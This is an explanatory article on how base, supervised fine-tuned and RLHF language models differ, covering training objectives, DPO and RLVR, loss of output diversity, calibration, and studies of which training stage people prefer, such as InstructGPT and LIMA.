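# Base, Supervised Fine-Tuned and RLHF Language Models: How They Differ and What Elo-Style Leaderboards Say About Them

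## What are base, supervised fine-tuned and RLHF models?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. They first train the network to continue text of all kinds, which produces a base model. Then they train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the classic recipe, they finish with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A developer can save a copy of the model after each stage, and these copies behave very differently.

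The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026) writes in *From Tokens to Agents* that a vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and that modern models are trained on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web.

### Pretraining

The first stage, pretraining, has a single objective. At each position in a text the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the quantity to minimise, averaged over the training texts, as

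$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and the $x$'s are the tokens of the text. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. So the formula rewards good prediction of whatever people have written, for whatever purpose they wrote it. Helpfulness and truth count only so far as they make text easier to predict.

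The user wants a task done, but a base model is trained to match the statistics of text. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch. For many goals, such as a funny reply, developers can't train the model on the user's goal directly because nobody can write a formula for it.

For example, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but then continued with irrelevant text, including the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a note on the calendar for 2009.

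Users of base models worked around this by writing prompts whose most natural continuation is the answer they want, often by putting a few solved examples first. The choice of prompt mattered enough that two OpenAI researchers competed, with an hour each, to find the best such prefix for the base model GPT-3, so that they could compare it fairly with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the model that made RLHF the standard recipe.

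### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT uses the same formula as pretraining but different text. Developers collect prompts with good answers and put each pair into a chat template, a fixed layout in which special marker tokens show where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. The model still receives the prompt as context, but the sum in the formula now runs over only the answer's tokens, so SFT trains the model to give high probability to each token of the example answer.

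About 40 contractors supplied the example answers for InstructGPT, and its SFT dataset had roughly 13,000 prompts. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used 939,344 prompts for a family of openly documented models, and other language models generated much of the text. In Lambert's small-scale exercise with a one-billion-parameter model, the base version rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives the same prompts short answers that stop where they should.

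SFT trains a model to imitate example answers. Each prompt comes with one target answer, and the loss penalizes any departure from it, whether a harmless synonym or a serious mistake. A model can also get worse at predicting the target answers while people rate its own answers higher. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models were overfitting after one pass through the data, as measured by prediction on unseen examples, yet training for more passes (they settled on 16) improved the ratings people gave the models' answers.

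### RLHF in two steps

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and RLHF builds on that. Its first step is to train a reward model: a language model, usually a copy of the SFT model, whose output layer gives one number for a prompt and answer together instead of probabilities for the next token. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and every ranking yields a set of pairs. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

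$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The formula rewards scoring the preferred answer above the rejected one. Behind it stands the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which only the gap between two scores matters. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that people should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

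A reward model can predict a labeller's preferences nearly as well as a second labeller could. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their labellers and tested them on the rest, the models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% when tested on labellers whose choices had been in the training data. A reward model also reduces a good deal of human disagreement to a single score.

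In the second step the SFT model writes its own answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

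The first term rewards answers that the reward model scores highly. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model it started as. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the SFT model's, so an answer that has become ten times as likely has $2.3\beta$ deducted from its reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase the reward.

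The penalty matters because the reward model is only an estimate. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may end up producing only a handful of high-scoring replies. The procedure therefore optimises a prediction of what a particular group of people would choose, while keeping the model within some distance of the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues say that this group was mostly their own labellers and researchers.

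### One request at three stages

The table uses invented replies to the request "Explain briefly why the sea is salty" to illustrate the kind of text that each stage tends to produce.

| Stage | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| Base model | Explain briefly why rivers are not salty. Explain briefly what causes the tides. Answer all questions in the space provided. |
| After SFT | The sea is salty because rivers carry dissolved minerals from rocks into it. The water evaporates and the salt remains. |
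| After RLHF | Rain slowly wears salt out of rocks, and rivers wash it into the sea. When seawater evaporates, the salt stays behind, so it has built up over millions of years. That's also why the Dead Sea, which has no outlet, is so salty! |

The first reply is a reasonable continuation, since a line like that often appears in a list of exam questions. Real base models did the same. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing InstructGPT, shows GPT-3 answering a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. Given the same request, InstructGPT began to explain the moon landing.

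The second and third replies give the same explanation. Many readers would choose the third because it is warmer and adds an example, but their choice would not be evidence that the model behind it contains more knowledge about the sea.

### Preference training without a reward model, and rewards without preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the RLHF objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known result that, for any reward $r$, the best model under the objective above is the SFT model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the new model and under the SFT model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels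 because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore put the scaled log ratios into the reward-model loss and train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

In one comparison by Lambert and colleagues, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while reinforcement learning against a reward model took about 28 hours on two. Average test scores were similar, with DPO slightly ahead, but the researchers had not tuned the reward model and thought that more effort might have raised the reinforcement learning scores.

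Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning and the KL penalty but replaces human judgement with a program that checks the answer. In Tülu 3, the reward was 10 if the check passed and 0 if it failed. The roughly 30,000 prompts consisted of school and competition mathematics problems with known solutions, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. RLVR works only where such a check exists, and it rewards correct results whether or not anyone would enjoy reading them.

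### Why the old names fit badly

InstructGPT was an RLHF model in the full sense because RLHF was its last and defining stage. Few current chat models fit that description. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, went through two rounds of supervised training and two of reinforcement learning, and only the last round used human-preference rewards, alongside verifiable ones.

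The recipes of 2026 add on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the student gets feedback as detailed as in SFT, but on text it wrote itself, as in RLVR. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained seven specialist teachers from one SFT checkpoint, six of them by reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model. They used preference-based rewards for document quality, which no program can check reliably. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), RLHF is one part of a final reinforcement learning stage that also uses verifiers and task success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. "Post-training" covers all of these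 methods, and "chat model" is the safer name for a conversational model trained with some mixture of them.

The term "base model" has also become less precise. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test base models for reasoning, defines them as models with no post-training, but it counts mid-training, a late phase that is now common, as part of pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training data often include text formatted as instructions. A model trained on many requests and their answers can therefore still meet the definition of a base model.

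Even a small amount of instruction data in pretraining can raise a base model's scores. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of a model that finished pretraining from the same checkpoint, one on natural text alone and the other with 7% instruction data added. The second version scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with comparable gains in mathematics and code. Some of what one developer credits to post-training may therefore already be present in another developer's base model, which is a problem for any test that measures improvement from the base model.

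### Preference, win rate and capability

A pairwise preference is one judge's choice between two answers to the same prompt. A model's win rate against another is the share of these comparisons in which judges chose its answer. This rate depends on the prompts, judges and opponents used; Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, compared each of their models with the same SFT model. It also doesn't measure how much better the chosen answer was, so choosing a correct answer over a dangerous error counts as much as choosing the friendlier of two correct ones. Public leaderboards such as Arena, a site where anyone can vote, fit Elo-style ratings to large numbers of these choices.

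Capability is what a model can do on tasks whose results can be checked, such as proving a theorem, writing a program or answering a question with a known answer. Measuring how post-training affects either quantity requires a same-base comparison, between models that share a base model and differ only in the training that followed. Otherwise a better base model could explain the whole difference.

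Lambert and colleagues released and tested Tülu 3 after every training stage. Between SFT and DPO, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 12.4% to 33.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rate using a language model as the judge and corrects for length. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 31.5% to 42.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with ten attempts allowed at each, its score fell from 86.2% to 83.9%. The win rates alone would show that the judge liked the model far better after DPO, but not that it had improved at mathematics and become slightly worse at programming.

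That leaves the questions of what changes in a model from one stage of training to the next when the base stays the same, and how much of that change people's votes can reveal.

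## How does behaviour change from one training stage to the next?

RLHF tends to make a model better at unfamiliar requests and its answers to any single request more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both effects in models built on the same base, Meta's LLaMA 7B. They compared an SFT model, an RLHF model trained from it, and best-of-16, which takes 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-16 uses the reward model but leaves the SFT model unchanged, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

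### Generalisation to unfamiliar requests

The models either summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human judges to compare each output with a reference answer. They tested generalisation with out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The summarisation models received news articles, while the instruction models received a public collection of varied prompts and then a harder set of "sequential instructions", requests whose steps build on one another.

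RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but comparing how well they generalise requires looking at how much each model's performance falls on unfamiliar inputs. In summarisation, both models' win rates fell by similar amounts between Reddit and the news. They also fell by similar amounts on the varied prompts. The RLHF model clearly lost less only on the sequential instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as requests move further from the training data, which might explain why RLHF models do so well with real users, whose requests vary widely. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one hard test set and one judge model.

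Best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarisation but did worse at instruction following. The summarisation result makes sense because the reward model stayed accurate on unfamiliar material, picking the human-preferred summary 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news.

### What happened to variety

To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They sampled at temperature 1, which means choosing tokens with exactly the probabilities the model assigns (lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens). They then scored each set of summaries in three ways:

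- Wording: how many different sequences of one to five words the set contains, adjusted for length.
- Meaning: a neural network turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs.
- Logic: a classifier judges whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, and contradictions raise the score.

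For a single post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less diverse in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though the logic score hardly differed. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. The reward model can't be the whole cause of this increase in similarity, because best-of-16 used the same reward model and its summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's.

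The trade-off between quality and diversity appeared only in summaries. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity, though Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work badly on longer answers. They also tried to recover some diversity by strengthening the KL penalty, which should keep the RLHF model closer to the more diverse SFT model. This reduced performance, as expected, but it also reduced diversity.

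### Where the variety goes in a newer model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the same question in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. Olmo's "Think" versions write out their reasoning before answering, while its "Instruct" versions answer directly. The "RL-Zero" versions are trained with RLVR directly from the base model. The table gives the average change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

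| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused most of the loss of variety here, so RLHF alone doesn't explain it. The size of the loss depended heavily on the data. Think's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT stage started from the already narrowed Think SFT model and regained some of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. Some models start out more varied than the target text, and fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the target's level of variety whether it starts above or below it.

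Training can also increase one kind of diversity while reducing another. On story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in Olmo's base model to 0.80 in its Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the Think model told much the same story in different words.

### When less variety is an improvement

Someone who asks for the sum of two numbers wants the same correct answer every time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the final Think model on 93%. Much of the base model's variety therefore consisted of mistakes, and removing those is an improvement.

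Karouzos and colleagues tested this reply by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. If post-training merely removed errors, the loss of diversity should disappear. Less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, the programming test, but 57–64% remained on mathematics and 83% on a test of instructions with checkable constraints. Removing errors therefore explains most of the loss on HumanEval but less than half of it on the other tasks.

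Variety among correct answers is also useful for majority voting, a common way to raise accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. Voting works best when the samples don't all repeat the same mistake. Two of the Olmo models had the same accuracy on algebra problems, about 49%, but one had twice the diversity among its correct answers. Majority voting over 16 samples raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

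The reply is weakest for prompts with many good answers. On story prompts, the final Olmo models showed 63% less diversity of meaning than the base model, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge saw only one story from each model, as a voter on a public leaderboard does, and neither can tell from one story that the model's next ten would be much like it.

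### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks require a model to be unpredictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each: Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after its full recipe, and Meta's Instruct model. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, every post-trained model strongly favoured 7, and the Instruct model chose it most of the time. The base models also favoured 7, but only mildly.

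West and Potts more or less concede that nobody needs a language model to pick random numbers, so they also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek in which the model chooses a hiding place. The best strategy in both games is to choose at random. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played against its most likely move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

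| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

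SFT and DPO each made the Tülu models easier to exploit, and the final reinforcement learning stage had a smaller effect on this. These exploitability scores are a worst case, because an ordinary opponent can't read a model's probabilities.

West and Potts also had people judge four-line poems by the 70B base model and two of its post-trained versions, in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference on each of four topics. A base-model poem won for originality on every topic but never for pleasantness. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The study is small, with five poems per model on each topic. It still bears directly on what votes measure, because the judges could recognise originality when asked about it but didn't prefer the more original poems.

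### Simulated people

Some researchers hope to use language models in place of human subjects, which only works if the simulated people differ from one another as real people do. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pairing a model that had been through preference training ("aligned") with one that had not. Each model simulated 150 people, who named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. The measure compares the variation between one simulated person's two answers to the variation between different people's answers. It is near zero if everyone draws on the same associations.

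Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored well below that. In a regression across the models, alignment lowered the score by about 0.5. A second test used judgements of which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third to estimate the probability that the population held more than one concept of each. The probabilities for people were 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, and alignment lowered the models' probabilities by about 0.08.

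The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but the study's design doesn't show that preference training caused all of it. Some pairs shared a base model but not an SFT stage. Two of the non-aligned models gave so many invalid colours that Murthy and colleagues left them out, which removed both Llama pairs from the colour comparison. The non-aligned models also scored far below humans, so alignment can explain only a small part of the gap between models and humans.

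### Style

Style also changes between stages, even when the model is asked to continue a text in someone else's style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of published texts from many genres and compared the continuations with what the human writers wrote next. They used a corpus-linguistics method that combines 67 grammatical features into six dimensions, one of which runs from "involved" (personal and interactive) to "informational" prose.

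Of all the models tested in English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human style. Its shift was about as large as the shift between the two halves of the human texts. The Instruct version of the same model failed badly on some texts and moved them all to nearly the same point, far towards the informational end. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well. Most of the chat models moved in the same direction, towards informational prose and more explicit references.

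The prompt may explain part of this. The base models simply continued the text, but the chat models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, so they needed an instruction to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words. Instructions can change a model's style a great deal. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, its style became closer to that of newer GPT-4 models than to its own style under a short prompt. The researchers found no base model that worked properly in Czech, so their finding that base models have an advantage applies only to English.

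### Similarity between models

If post-training pushes every model towards the same kind of answer, models from different companies should also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

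For comparison, randomly paired answers to different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Part of this gap is expected, because two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had similarities above 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown how much of that similarity is peculiar to machines.

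Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, making it the fourth most common image after the river, a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there were many rarer ones. These answers are still very repetitive, but time was one of the least varied of the study's twelve topics.

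Jiang and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show which training stage made the models similar. The models may resemble one another because their developers used similar web data or trained on text from one another's models.

### How each objective could cause narrowing

Suppose 60% of the people who write training examples would answer a question with A and 40% with B. Each example contains only one answer, but over many examples the SFT loss averages $-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to A. This average is smallest at $p = 0.6$, so with enough data the model learns to reproduce the writers' mix of answers. SFT makes a model's answers less varied when the writers are few or alike, which fits the loss of variety that followed Olmo's two-teacher dataset.

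A model that maximises reward has no reason to preserve that 60:40 split. If A scores even slightly higher, the best policy is to answer A every time, and only the KL penalty prevents this. For example, imagine an SFT model that knows four jokes about coffee. The reward model gives joke B 1.1, jokes A and C 1.0, and joke D 0.9. The formula behind DPO, which multiplies each SFT probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, gives the ideal RLHF model:

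| Joke | Reward | SFT | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 40% | 28% | 14% | 0.9% |
| B | 1.1 | 30% | 56% | 78% | 98.7% |
| C | 1.0 | 20% | 14% | 7% | 0.4% |
| D | 0.9 | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Chance that two samples are the same joke | | 30% | 41% | 64% | 97% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of people prefer B to A. With a weak penalty, even that majority is enough to make B almost the only joke the model produces.

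The example also predicts that a stronger penalty preserves variety, but Kirk and colleagues found the opposite. The formula describes the best possible model for a given reward, and real training evidently didn't produce that model. The formula explains why narrowing could happen, but it shouldn't be used to predict how much.

The raters themselves may add to the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

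$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for it, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. If several answers are equally useful, the ideal RLHF model raises each one's starting probability to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales. Suppose the four jokes are equally good, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Then $\gamma$ is 5, and joke A rises from 40% to 79% just because it was already the most common.

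To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct and checked whether the more probable answer received a higher rating for helpfulness. It did, and they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. This is good evidence that raters favour text to which a base model assigns high probability, but weaker evidence of bias, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the better-written one may also be more predictable.

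If narrowing only hides the other answers, a different prompt might bring them back. *Verbalized Sampling* asks the model for, say, five jokes together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers without them worked about as well. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities without probabilities and 87% with them. A small Llama model did slightly better with them.

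Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made at the time of use can't fix repetitiveness on their own. Their main evidence is that Olmo's Think models stayed just as repetitive when made to answer without reasoning first. Asking for several answers at once is a different intervention, though, and it does seem to help.

### Calibration

When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, using questions from the MMLU exam. The base model's curve lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, and the post-trained model's curve departed from it noticeably. Yet post-training barely changed GPT-4's average score on a set of multiple-choice exams, which went from 73.7% to 74.0%.

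Sharpening would produce this combination. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% and another 40%, and the likelier one is right 60% of the time. Raising both probabilities to the power 5, as in the joke example, lifts the model's confidence to 88%. It still picks the same answer, so its accuracy stays at 60%. This is only an illustration, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happened to GPT-4.

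*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar pattern in three open models built on Mistral 7B, judging their confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact words. The base model and the SFT version were fairly well calibrated, but the version with DPO added was significantly worse. The paper's explanation is the same as for the 60:40 example. The loss in pretraining and SFT is smallest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, and DPO's loss doesn't have that property. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Reasoning step by step before answering could also harm calibration, so preference training isn't the only cause of poor calibration.

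The damage to calibration is at least partly reversible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model to correct the confidence of a post-trained one. On medical exam questions, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO had an average gap of 25.2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and the correction reduced it to 5.4. The base model can come from a different developer. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B reduced the gap for OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2 points to 7.0.

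## Which stage do people prefer in controlled comparisons?

OpenAI's labellers compared answers from GPT-3 and two tuned versions of it. They preferred the SFT model's answers to the base model's, and the RLHF model's answers to both. Few later studies test this order as directly, because most change the base model or the training data along with the training method. That makes it hard to tell which change affected people's preferences.

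### All three stages of GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues recruited their labellers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which answers were better. Nineteen labellers later answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi, 17% were American, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

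The test prompts came from OpenAI API customers whose prompts were not in the training data. About 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering. The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in most cases.

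| Opponent (all with 175 billion parameters) | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prefix of solved examples | 71% |
| SFT model | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

InstructGPT did about as well against the prompted GPT-3 as against the SFT model, so these rates alone don't show which of those two people preferred. In direct comparisons, people preferred the SFT model to the prompted GPT-3. Plain GPT-3 came last, well behind the prompted version.

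The comparisons might have favoured the tuned models, because the labellers had produced the training data and the prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT. To check, Ouyang and colleagues used a second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, and found that they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The second group came from the same two suppliers, though, so its agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

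### A small model that beat a large one

Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. But GPT-3 scored higher on tests with known answers. The table below gives scores out of 100 when each prompt included solved examples. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, while DROP and SQuADv2 test whether it can answer questions about a paragraph. The translation score measures overlap with a human translation.

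| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | RLHF without pretraining text, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| SQuADv2 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 52.0 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 | 26.6 |

In reading, reasoning and translation, the small InstructGPT scored about the same as its own base model, or slightly worse, and far below the large GPT-3. RLHF had made it much more useful to these customers without making it as capable as the larger model. GPT-3's greater ability was of little use to customers when it responded to their requests by writing more requests.

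The last column is even stronger evidence that preferences can fail to reflect a change in capability. The researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning because RLHF alone was lowering test scores. The version without that text scored 18 points lower on SQuADv2 and 10 points lower on translation. Yet adding the text made no large difference to labellers' preferences. Their prompts rarely required the skills that had declined.

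The labellers were rewarding more than good manners. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The larger InstructGPT models also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which labellers had preferred to a GPT-3 model over a hundred times larger, did slightly worse on this test than GPT-3 of the same size.

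The preference result still mattered to a company choosing how to spend its money. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. For these customers' requests, training with less than 2% of the original computing raised satisfaction more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

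### How much depends on the examples

The FLAN and T0 models in the first table were also made with SFT, starting from the same base as OpenAI's own SFT model. Each was trained on about a million examples, while OpenAI's was trained on about 13,000 prompts. Yet FLAN and T0 beat OpenAI's SFT model only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues think that the public collections contain too many tasks that are easy to score automatically and too little of the open-ended writing that customers wanted. The result of comparing RLHF with SFT therefore depends heavily on which SFT model is used.

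*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how few examples SFT needs. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. They chose 750 of these for quality and variety from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories. They wrote another 200 in a consistent, helpful tone and took the last 50 from an existing dataset.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They could choose either answer or say that neither was significantly better.

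| Opponent | LIMA's answer equal or preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard, from Google | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

These percentages count every tie in LIMA's favour. In the same data, people preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time. Still, LIMA did remarkably well against commercial products for a model trained on a thousand examples.

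Zhou and colleagues emphasize the win over DaVinci003 because RLHF was supposed to be the better method. But the two models had different base models, so LIMA's base, LLaMA 65B, may partly explain the win. Testing the two methods would require an RLHF version of LLaMA 65B, which the experiment didn't include. The fifth opponent did share LIMA's base, but was fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. People tended to prefer LIMA. This supports the value of carefully selecting training examples, but it doesn't show how SFT compares with RLHF, because both models were trained with SFT.

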